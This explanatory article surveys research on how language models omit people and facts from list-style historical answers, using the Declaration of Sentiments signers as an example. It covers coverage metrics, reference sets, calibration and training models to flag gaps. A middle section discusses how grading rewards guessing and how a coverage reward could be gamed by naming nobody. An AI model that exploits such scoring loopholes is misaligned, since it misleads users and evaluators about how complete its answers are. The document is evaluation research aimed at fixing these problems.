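In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, with a measure that also rewards answers for including more facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, give its formula as

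min(S / K, 1)

S is the number of supported facts in the answer, and K is the number required for full marks. The formula doesn't depend on which facts they are. If K is 8, an answer with eight true facts about Stanton gets full marks even though it names only one of the 100 signers. The invented eight-name answer, with seven correct names, gets 7/8, or 87.5%. Setting K to 100 would give that answer its true coverage of 7%, but only someone who already knew how many people signed could choose that number.

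Researchers often base K, the number of facts an answer needs to count as complete, on what models produce. *VERISCORE* (2024), which checks claims against web search results, sets K to the median number of facts in the models' answers. If most models name eight signers of a document, an answer that names eight counts as complete, even if more people signed it.

Researchers still use both approaches. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplements the biography test with open-source models and still measures only precision. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a median for K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. This avoids a misleading percentage, but an answer that gives eight facts about Stanton still scores the same as one that names eight signers.

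AI companies also report errors more fully than omissions. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives only the rates of false claims on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. A companion chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the number of correct claims per response. GPT-5 with thinking had a lower rate of incorrect claims than the earlier o3 model (4.5% compared with 12.7%), but it also made slightly fewer correct claims per response (7.2 compared with 7.7). The chart doesn't show whether that difference was padding or information the user needed.

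### Comparing an answer with source texts

To identify what is missing, a test needs something to compare the answer with. Dejl and colleagues use a collection of background texts about the question. They sort the relevant facts in those texts into a set that the answer covers, called "in", and a set that it leaves out, called "out". The score is

|in| / (|in| + |out|)

If the texts contained the full list of signers and no other relevant facts, the eight-name answer would score 7 / (7 + 93), or 7%. The "out" set would also contain the 93 missing names. The researchers tried three ways of sorting the facts, all using a language model.

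In the first method, the model splits the answer and the texts into atomic statements and discards any that aren't relevant to the question. It then compares the rest in pairs to see whether one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. For example, "Stanton and Mott signed the declaration" entails "Mott signed the declaration", so an answer with the first statement covers the second. If the answer has *a* statements and the texts have *c*, the method needs 2*ac* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons. For an answer with 8 names and a list of 100, that is 11,500.

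In the second method, the model writes questions about the facts in the texts and the answer. It answers each question once from the texts and once from the answer, then compares the results. If the texts answer "Who chaired the meeting?" and the model's answer doesn't, that fact is missing. This takes much less work because the model compares only answers to the same question.

The third method is to give a model the user's question, the texts and the answer together, and ask it which facts the answer covers and which it leaves out.

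Dejl and colleagues tested each method with five models on two data sets, WikiContradict and ConflictBank. Both contain texts that contradict one another and answers that reflect only some of the texts, so the researchers could estimate how complete each answer should look. They then measured how often the scores agreed with these estimates. They also checked 50 WikiContradict results by hand, using the best model for each method.

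| Method | WikiContradict | ConflictBank | Fully correct in the check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing statements | Worst with all five models | Worst with all five models | 48% |
| Comparing answers to questions | Worse than asking directly with four models, no clear difference with one | Better than asking directly with three models | 66% |
| Asking directly | Best with four models | Better than comparing answers with one model, no clear difference with one | 88% |

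The simplest method, asking the model directly, also had the best average result across the two sets, 0.85 with Llama 4, compared with 0.81 for the best version of the question method. Dejl and colleagues suggest that comparing statements does badly because the model gets each pair without the surrounding text. Methods with several steps can also carry an early mistake through to the end.

Asking directly was less reliable on ConflictBank's long texts. The researchers read a few of the results and found that the model sometimes failed to recognize a fact from the text when the answer worded it differently. The results also depended more on the choice of model, with a standard deviation across models of 0.044 for asking directly and 0.009 for the question method.

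The 88% figure comes from a small sample of the data set that better suited the method. Much of the task was checking whether an answer mentioned both sides of a contradiction, which is easier than checking for 100 names. Models also tend to miss items deliberately removed from a list they are reviewing. Searching for each signer's name separately would be safer than asking a model who is missing.

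Scores from different methods aren't interchangeable either. In another experiment, models were told to be comprehensive and answered 500 questions from a Reddit forum using three web texts per question. gpt-oss-120b, which gave the most complete answers, scored 0.71 by the question method and 0.83 by asking directly. Dejl and colleagues think the question method gives lower scores because it divides the texts into more facts.

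All three methods treat the background texts as reliable. If one of those texts repeated the false claim that Susan B. Anthony signed the declaration, a correct answer would lose marks for leaving her out.

### Weighting facts by importance

Counting every fact equally can make a good short answer look poor. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic. They combine the ratings into a weight and calculate

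weighted coverage = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the reference facts

In their tests of six small or older models, the models covered the few most important facts better than the full set.

Such weights make sense for a question about the leaders at Seneca Falls, but they could hide omissions when the question is about everyone who signed. If the seven correctly named signers each had a weight of 1 and the other 93 each had a weight of 0.1, the eight-name answer's weighted coverage would be 7 / 16.3, or 43%, instead of 7%. A model that rates importance by fame would also give little weight to the omissions that the test is supposed to find. Reporting both figures would show how much the weights change the result.

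Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage, but their results are mixed. On LongFact prompts, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. On biographies, the highest precision was only 14.1%, compared with the 58.3% that Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT on the same 183 people. One likely reason is that the reference sets for biographies averaged 11 facts, taken from passages retrieved by a search, so a true statement that those passages didn't support would count against a model.

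Questions with a fixed set of right answers give a clearer result. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on human genes and checked their answers against databases that specialists maintain. Some questions had several right answers, such as a gene's alternative names, the proteins related to it or the tissues where it is active. On these, precision was almost always higher than coverage. Across models, F1, which combines the two, correlated more strongly with coverage (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86). Differences in F1 therefore mostly reflected how many right answers a model left out.

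These were multiple-choice questions, so the models left out right answers that were in the prompt, whereas they would have to come up with the signers' names themselves. On separate questions with one right answer, the models did better on well-studied genes than on those with little published research. Huang and colleagues didn't make this comparison for questions with several right answers, so the results don't show whether the models mostly leave out obscure genes.

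### Building a reference set for a historical event

No database lists the participants in most historical events, so a researcher has to build a reference set from several sources. The first step is to decide who belongs in it, for example only the signers at Seneca Falls or everyone who attended. One document names the 100 signers, but perhaps 300 people attended, and the other names would have to come from letters, diaries and newspapers.

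| Source | What it provides | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory list | Names recorded at the time | People who took part but did not or could not sign |
| Muster roll, payroll or membership roll | Ordinary participants, sometimes with dates and occupations | Unpaid helpers, relatives, and people who came and went between counts |
| Wikidata | A unique identifier for each person, often with alternative names | People whom later writers and editors passed over |
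| Specialist dictionary | Researched biographies | People outside the editors' idea of the field |

Wikidata is the easiest of these to search by computer, but it is a poor choice as the only source. For *Contrastive Entity Coreference and Disambiguation for Historical Texts* (Arora, Silcock and colleagues, 2024), students identified the people in 157 US newswire articles from 1958 to 1961. Of 1,137 mentions, 239 (21%) referred to someone without a Wikipedia entry. The share of people without an entry was probably higher than 21%, because the 220 people who had one averaged about four mentions each. Everyone in these articles had also appeared in the news, which most people in a petition or a strike never did.

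Reference sources are especially likely to leave out women. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Rossiter's count for the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* shows that a specialist dictionary may be no better. A reference set built from such sources would overstate a model's coverage, because the people missing from the sources are often missing from the model's answers too.

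The researcher must then work out which names refer to the same person. Newspapers might call Jacqueline Kennedy "Mrs. John Kennedy", and "Jack Kennedy" could be a president or a city councilman. The best program that Arora and colleagues tested handled 78% of the mentions correctly, including those of people with no Wikipedia page, so someone needs to check the matches by hand. Each entry should include every known spelling and married name, so that a model gets credit for "Smallbridge" as well as "Smalldridge".

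If researchers also record which source each name came from, they can see whether a model covers people found in Wikidata much better than people found only on a roll.

Specialists can fill some of the remaining gaps. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete" and identified the main test it left out. A model developer also noted that the answer lacked crucial information but didn't identify the test. A historian of women's rights might similarly spot a missing organizer, though probably not all 93 missing signers.

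Models' answers can improve the reference set too. If a model names someone who isn't in the set, the researcher should look for evidence that the person took part. Anyone confirmed should be added to the set used to score every model. Otherwise, a model's precision would fall when it correctly named a participant the set had missed.

### Coverage by popularity and over repeated answers

Researchers can check whether the missing people are the obscure ones by dividing the reference set into tiers by popularity and calculating coverage for each tier. A single coverage figure doesn't show this. The tiers should be broad, because Wikipedia page views barely distinguish one little-known person from another. People without a Wikipedia article can form their own tier.

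One answer is also too little evidence, since a model may give different names the next time. A better measure is each person's naming rate:

naming rate = answers that name the person / all answers

The table shows what the results might look like if a researcher asked a model 20 times who signed the declaration. The numbers and the sizes of the tiers are invented.

| Tier | Signers | Average naming rate | Named at least once | Never named |
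|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10 | 65% | 10 | 0 |
| Less well known | 20 | 5% | 8 | 12 |
| No Wikipedia article | 70 | 0.5% | 6 | 64 |
| All signers | 100 | 7.9% | 24 | 76 |

The average naming rate for all signers equals the average coverage of the 20 answers. That figure would be about the same for this model, a model that gives the same eight correct names every time, and a model that picks eight signers at random. After 20 answers, though, the repeating model would have named only eight people in total, and the random one about 81.

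Across these tiers, well-known signers are 130 times as likely to appear in an answer as those without an article, but this ratio is unreliable because the 0.5% rate rests on only seven mentions. Very low rates take many answers to measure. To be reasonably sure that a model names Rhoda Palmer less than 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 300 answers in a row without her.

The question should keep the same wording and language throughout, because Guey and colleagues found that the language affects which inventors a model names. A second set of answers, this time to a request for 100 names, would show how much of the gap comes from short lists.

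### Estimating a total when no list survives

For many events, nobody knows how many people took part. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can sometimes give an estimate. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Historians can use two lists of names in the same way. Suppose a newspaper names 20 people who took part in a strike, a collection of letters names 15, and 10 people are on both lists. The newspaper has two-thirds of the people in the letters. If it also has two-thirds of all the strikers, there were 30:

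estimated total = (names on list 1 × names on list 2) / names on both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 different people, so about five of the estimated 30 are missing from both. An answer that named ten strikers would cover an estimated 33% of the total, compared with 40% of the combined list. With so few names, the estimate of 30 could be off by about seven people in either direction by chance alone.

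The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when famous people are likely to be on both. Suppose 100 people took part, 15 of them famous. The newspaper names all 15 famous people and five others. The letters name 14 of the famous people and one other person, whom the newspaper doesn't mention. The lists are as long as before but now share 14 names, so the estimate is (20 × 15) / 14, or about 21. That is also the number of different people on the two lists, so the record would seem complete even though 79 people are missing.

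Estimating the famous and the obscure separately shows that the method works only for the famous. For them, the calculation gives (15 × 14) / 14 = 15, which is right. For the obscure, it requires dividing by zero, because none of them is on both lists. A common correction adds one to each count before the calculation and subtracts one from the result. This gives 11 obscure people instead of the true 85, because the lists contain too little information about the obscure to support an estimate.

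Lists can also overlap too little. If one came from a dictionary of notable women and the other from a directory of clergymen, hardly anyone would be on both, and the estimate would be far too high. Missing a match because a name is spelled differently on each list also raises the estimate. In the strike example, one missed match would cut the overlap from 10 to 9 and raise the estimate from 30 to 33.

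Answers from two language models make a particularly bad pair of lists because both models probably learned from much of the same text and tend to give the same names. Court records and private letters would be better, since different people made them for different reasons. Even then, if both sources are likely to overrepresent prominent people, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

A related method uses repeated answers from one model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate how much a model could still produce from how many items it has produced only once or twice. In its basic form, the number of new names to expect from asking as many times again is

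n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

where n₁ is the number of names that have appeared exactly once, n₂ the number that have appeared twice, and so on. If 12 signers appeared once, five twice, two three times and none exactly four or more times, the same number of further answers should add about nine new signers. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version because the basic one is unstable.

Researchers asked nine models for mathematical theorems 30,000 times each, requesting 20 at a time, and checked the names against reference works. They then estimated each model's total, including theorems it had not produced. GPT-4o produced fewer different theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo (702 against 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064). They ran a similar test with human diseases.

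Li and colleagues report that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but the detailed results range from 19% to 100%. In 22 of 36 cases, the models had already produced more than half of the estimated total.

These estimates concern what a model can produce, not how many people took part in an event. If a model never encoded that Palmer signed, asking it repeatedly would not reveal that she was missing.

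### Extracting what a model knows

GPTKB is a much larger attempt to find out what a model can state. Its creators asked GPT-4.1 for facts about one subject, then about every new person, place or thing named in those facts, and so on. The version that Ghosh and colleagues audited contains about 100 million statements on 6.1 million subjects, including 1.2 million people. It cost more than $14,000 to build.

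Such a collection could help explain why an answer leaves someone out. If GPTKB included the fact that Palmer signed the declaration, her absence from an ordinary answer about the signers would not be due to missing knowledge. Her absence from GPTKB would be harder to interpret, because the process queries the model about a person only after the model has mentioned her in connection with something else. Someone the model always leaves out would therefore never be included.

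A language model checked a sample of GPTKB's statements against search results and classified about 75% of them as true. Accuracy didn't fall noticeably as the process moved further from its starting point, even though fewer of the subjects there were in Wikidata. On average, 43% of the subjects sampled at each stage had Wikidata entries. This suggests that GPT-4.1 can produce accurate statements about many obscure subjects, but it selected which facts to give and may have left out those it was less likely to get right. Some of the subjects missing from Wikidata may also be invented.

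GPTKB has its own biases as a reference set for history. More than 75% of its dated facts are from after 1917, and English-speaking countries account for almost 44% of the nationalities. It lists slightly more women than men, but it gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so this doesn't show that the model contains information about more women than men. The occupation "suffragist" appears 469 times and never for anyone recorded as male, although men also campaigned for women's votes.

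A researcher can also find some of GPTKB's omissions without an outside list. Marriage is mutual, yet only 16% of the marriages in GPTKB appear in both spouses' entries. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of the one-sided cases and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the expected spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time and someone else's name in the remaining cases. Some of the original statements were probably false, so not every missing half was a real omission. The same check would work for historical actors. If a model's answer about Palmer includes her signing of the declaration, but its list of all the signers omits her, its own answers show that the list is incomplete.

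## Whether models can be trained to say an account is incomplete

When a model lists eight signers of the Declaration of Sentiments, the person who asked rarely has the full list to check against. An accurate warning that names are missing would help. Researchers have trained models to admit that they don't know an answer and to state how confident they are in the answers they give, but estimating how much of a list is missing is a different skill. Most of the evidence on that skill comes from math problems, encyclopedia passages and reference material, which are very different from history recalled from memory.

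### Disclaimers, estimates and specific flags

A blanket disclaimer is a sentence that a model attaches to every answer, such as "This list may not be complete." A calibrated estimate gives an amount, such as "These are probably under a third of the signers." Estimates are calibrated if they match actual coverage across many answers, so that lists a model calls 30% complete contain about 30% of the people on average. A specific flag identifies what is missing, such as "I have little on the local organizers." For the invented eight-name answer, a good specific flag would mention the signers who didn't plan the convention, because the answer names all five planners but only two of the other 95 signers.

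A disclaimer on every answer might teach a first-time user that models forget people, but it can't help that user decide which answers to check. A warning can help with that only if the model sometimes leaves it out. Suppose 60% of a model's lists of participants are seriously incomplete. If every list has the disclaimer, a reader who sees it should still think there is a 60% chance that the list is seriously incomplete. Now suppose the model instead adds a warning to 90% of its incomplete lists and 20% of its complete ones. A list with the warning then has an 87% chance of being incomplete, and a list without it has a 16% chance.

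### Why grading favors silence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

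Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a guess pays only if the model is more than 90% sure.

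Kalai and colleagues write about false statements, but their argument also applies to omissions. For long answers, they suggest counting an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. Adding "about 90 others signed" to a list of seven real signers can't improve that grade, and it could lower it if the figure is wrong. A test of coverage counts only the names, so it gives no credit for the sentence either. A model therefore scores at least as well on both kinds of test if it doesn't mention the people it leaves out.

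Confidence targets could make omissions more common. Suppose a model can recall 20 more possible signers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the target applies to each name. The model should name all 20 if the target is 0.5, but none if it is 0.9, even though about 12 of them signed. It isn't penalized for leaving them out without saying so.

A model that lists people may be unable to avoid both false names and missing ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on models that generalize beyond their training data. For broad classes of formal languages, such a model must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. If something similar holds for lists of people, better grading can't eliminate both kinds of error, but it could still reward a model for saying that names are missing.

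### Training models to admit ignorance

*R-Tuning* (2024), by Zhang, Diao and colleagues, was an early method for teaching models to say "I don't know". They compared a model's answers with the correct ones, then trained it to say it was sure of the answers it had got right and unsure of those it had got wrong. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in the paragraphs it wrote. They rewarded it when those statements helped a simulated reader give accurate probabilities for the answers to related questions.

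Later work mostly adjusts the rewards used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests different sizes of reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *LoVeC* (2025), a model ends each sentence of a long answer with a score from 0 to 10 for how certain it is that the sentence is correct. Such scores could help a reader spot a doubtful sentence about Susan B. Anthony, but they would not show that the answer leaves out Rhoda Palmer, because the model scores only the sentences it writes.

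In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made school math problems unsolvable by removing a number, then rewarded small models for reporting the gap instead of making up a value. A model that reported the gap received the missing number and could earn a further reward for solving the problem. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters detected 4.6% of the incomplete problems in one test set, or 45.7% when the prompt warned that information might be missing. After training, it detected 90.8%.

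Half of the training problems were complete, and a model lost points if it asked for information it didn't need. Qiu and colleagues consider this balance critical, because a model trained only on incomplete problems would learn to report gaps everywhere, as a blanket disclaimer does. Their task is easier than answering a historical question in one important way, since a careful reader can tell when a math problem is missing a number. Nothing in the question "Who signed the Declaration of Sentiments?" shows that a complete answer needs 100 names.

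### A reward for accurate estimates of coverage

Reference sets would allow researchers to train completeness flags directly. They could collect many events with full lists of participants, such as ships' crews, petitions and prize committees. For each event, the model would name the people who took part and state a coverage c, its estimate of the share of the full list that it had named. A program would match the names to the reference set, allowing for different spellings, and calculate the true coverage r. The model would then lose

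(c − r)²

points. Claiming 0.9 when r is 0.3 costs 0.36, whereas claiming 0.35 costs only 0.0025.

With a squared-error penalty, a model that is unsure of the true coverage, r, also does best on average by reporting its expected value. If r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, claiming 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.04, while claiming either 0.1 or 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.08. If an answer states no coverage, the program could score it as a claim of 1, because readers tend to assume a bare list is complete. Omitting the 93 missing signers without saying so would then give a penalty of 0.86.

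On its own, this penalty has an obvious loophole. A model that names nobody and claims a coverage of zero is perfectly accurate and loses nothing. The reward therefore has to include coverage, along with a penalty for wrong names so that the model doesn't fill its list with guesses. One possible formula is

reward = r − λw − (c − r)²

Here w is the number of wrong names divided by the size of the reference set, and λ sets the penalty for a wrong name. Ignoring a usually small effect on the last term, adding a name raises the expected score if the person's chance of having taken part is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is Kalai and colleagues' confidence target in another form, with λ = 1 matching a target of 0.5 and λ = 9 a target of 0.9.

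The table applies the formula to five invented answers about the 100 signers, with λ = 1.

| Answer | True coverage (r) | Wrong names (w) | Stated coverage (c) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 names, 7 correct, with an inflated claim | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.63 |
| The same 8 names, with a modest claim | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 60 names, 40 correct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
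| 100 names, 40 correct | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

A model could still give the average coverage of its training events every time. Researchers could check for this by comparing its squared errors with those of a constant guess. As with the math problems, the training questions should include some that the model can answer in full, such as who planned the convention.

The same penalty could train specific flags if the model stated a separate coverage for each group of people. For the eight-name answer, accurate figures would be 100% for the planners and 2% for the other signers. Testing would have to use different events from training, since a model trained on the signers might just learn their names. It's also unclear whether a model trained on events with full lists would give good estimates for a strike or revolt without one. Capture–recapture could provide rough totals for some of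 those events.

There is no known published attempt to train a model with this kind of reward. In the closest work, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give several answers to a question, each with a stated confidence. Its reward was one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of its confidences. On a data set of medical cases in which several diagnoses could be right, the model gave three diagnoses at once and averaged 0.77 correct ones per case. A model trained to give a single diagnosis averaged 0.65 over three attempts. But the first diagnosis listed by the multiple-answer model was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model's answers.

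A model's confidence in each name it gives doesn't show how many names it left out. If a model named eight signers of a document with a confidence of 0.9 each, the reader could expect about 7.2 of the names to be correct but wouldn't know whether there were eight signers or 100. Confidence in individual answers shows how likely it is that something is missing only when a question has exactly one right answer. If a model gave three answers to such a question, with confidences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, there would be a 30% chance that the right answer wasn't among them.

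### Can a model estimate what it lacks?

A model can estimate how complete its account is without having learned the missing names. If it never encoded that Palmer signed, it can't report that she in particular is missing. But if it has learned that 100 people signed, it can count the eight names it gave and report that they are about 8% of the total. Without the total, it could go by similar events, since petitions usually have far more signers than a model can name. It could also compare its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. If new names keep appearing, there are probably more to come.

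These estimates will be wrong for some events. If nearly all the text about a strike concerns its leaders, a model might estimate that a dozen people took part in a walkout of 400 and overstate how complete its account is. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) distinguishes between finding one fact in a model's parameters and finding many facts and recognizing when the search is complete. Even a model that always recognized when it had run out of names would be detecting only the limits of its own knowledge, and the names it had listed could be a small fraction of the people who took part.

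In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate how much of a document they haven't seen. They showed six models some of a document's passages and asked what share of the total these made up. The documents were 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. Four of the six models did worse than always guessing the average share. The best, GPT-oss-120b, had an R² of 0.43 on Wikipedia, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant guess. When the true share was close to zero, all six tended to overestimate it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered that it had nearly all the passages.

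Kim and colleagues then applied conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on other documents to put a margin around each new estimate. The margin had to be 0.38 in either direction for GPT-oss-120b, and 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to contain the true share 90% of the time. An estimate of 0.5 from GPT-oss-120b would therefore mean a true share anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, a range that reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use to a reader.

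None of these models was among the strongest available, and the researchers prompted them for estimates but didn't train them to make any. Training might therefore improve the results considerably. But the models were judging passages in the prompt, and they could do worse with events they had to recall.

Finding a gap may be harder than estimating its size. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked them to list what had been deleted. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking did best, with an average F1 of 71.2%, but its scores ranged from 95.4% on number sequences to 30.9% on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, all three models they tested identified the added lines with F1 scores of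 nearly 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant parts of a text, because a deleted line leaves nothing for it to pick out. Consistent with this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing. A numbered form with 100 blanks might similarly help a model detect how many signers it hasn't named, though nobody seems to have tried this with historical lists.

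AbsenceBench is very different from recalling history because the models had the complete original in the prompt. A model that answers from memory has no original to compare with its list, so noticing what is missing should be harder. But the scores are for models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Instructions instead of training

If an instruction in the prompt reliably made models report gaps, developers might not need to train them to do so. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested such an instruction in a small pilot in November 2026. Each case combined reference material with a three-part question. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the applicant needs and whether an average grade of 70% is enough. The material covered one, two or all three parts. Two models answered 30 cases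 five times each. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two, then judged every part of every answer, including its own answers.

Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% when a stronger model judged the answers. The instruction also led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers that the material did contain.

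This is weaker evidence than it seems that models can be trained to say an account is incomplete. Mohammadi counted a model as correct whether it said "I don't know" about a part that wasn't covered or left that part out. The low rates therefore show that the models almost stopped filling gaps with their own claims, but not how often they told the user about the gaps. The models also sometimes dropped qualifications, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". A similar change in a historical answer, from "the signers included" to "the signers were", would remove the only sign that the list is incomplete.

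The pilot also gave the models a limited text in the prompt, which they could compare with each part of the question. A model answering from memory can't look through everything it has stored about Seneca Falls. An instruction to use only stored information might lead it to leave out doubtful names without helping it estimate how many were missing.

### Training models to leave out less

Another approach is to train a model to produce the names it tends to omit. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, did this with countries. After the words "I live in", the model GPT-2 was nine times as likely to continue with Canada as with Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The researchers compared the probabilities for 127 countries with each country's share of all the English speakers in those countries. They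 counted a country as erased if its population share was more than three times its probability. Their measure of erasure adds up

p × log(p / q)

for all the erased countries, where p is a country's population share and q is the probability that the model gives it. A country with a 6% share and a 1% probability adds about 0.11.

To reduce the total, they fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on variations of the prompt. After five rounds, little erasure remained, even for prompts with pronouns the model hadn't seen in training. The improvement was smaller for prompts with new verbs. Fine-tuning also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 5%.

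*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gain in variety. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters and sampled it repeatedly on six categories it hadn't trained on. The share of items in each target set that it produced at least once rose from 27% to about 60%, while the share of its answers that belonged in the set fell from 75% to between 66% and 71%.

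Both experiments suggest that training can bring out names a model has stored but rarely gives. GPT-2 could already produce the names of all 127 countries, so this kind of training wouldn't help with signers whose names a model never stored. Population also gives some basis for deciding how often a model should mention Pakistan, but there is no obvious equivalent for historical people such as Palmer. And naming more people on average still doesn't show the reader who is missing from a particular answer.

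### Search, longer thinking and requests for more names

For the signers at Seneca Falls, web search is better than any warning that the account is incomplete, because the full list is online. A warning matters more when no such list exists or the model doesn't find it. Searches can also be incomplete. In a separate part of SeekerGym, models had to find an article's passages by writing search queries. Without hints about what was missing, the best model found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles, although all of them were available.

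When Kim and colleagues showed the models an article's structure with markers for the missing passages, Qwen3-235B's share rose from 41.0% to 57.6%. A specific flag might therefore help a model search as well as warn the reader. But a model may mistake a partial list for a complete one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) compared partial lists with lists that were complete for a narrower group, and models clearly made more errors with the partial lists in 12 of 15 combinations of model and prompt. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't change the incentives, since the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

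Thinking recovers some stored facts, but it doesn't reliably make an account complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The models had to answer from memory, so this test is closer to historical recall than the others. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, only one for 45.3%, and a wrong answer or neither account for the remaining 2.4%. At least one of the 32 models gave both accounts for 81.2% of the questions, so asking a second model could recover some omissions. No model gave both for the other 206 questions.

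Thinking raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but lowered it slightly for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In two of the cases that got worse, the model gave both accounts when thinking was off, but when it was on, the model treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

Models trained to think at length may also be less likely to say that information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with counterparts trained only to follow instructions. The thinking models were worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, many of which lacked necessary information. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their thinking but continued past that point. The researchers then fine-tuned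 four models with a reward that penalized this extra thinking. On average, the models improved by 14.7% at declining to answer, and their thinking became 44% shorter.

Asking for 100 names can bring out signers that a model recalls but would leave off a shorter list. It also carries the greatest risk of invented people, because a model that runs out of names must either stop short of 100 or make some up. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that the risk is highest for facts that appear rarely in the training text. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Who signed a particular document is just as arbitrary. Their result covers questions with one right answer, though, so it doesn't give an error rate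 for long lists.

An invented signer could also be harder to catch than a false mention of Susan B. Anthony, whom a reader can rule out by looking her up. A search for an invented farmer will probably find nothing, but a search for a real farmer who signed might find nothing too. A reader can be sure only by checking the full list of signers, and most strikes and revolts have no full list of participants.

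*Judging Is Not Enumerating* recommends that people "budget for omission" in lists that no rule can generate. Completeness flags could make that easier and would work well alongside the other methods. After searching and thinking, a model might list 15 signers as certain, mark ten more as doubtful, and add that it had probably left out about 80 others, few of whom had helped to plan the convention.
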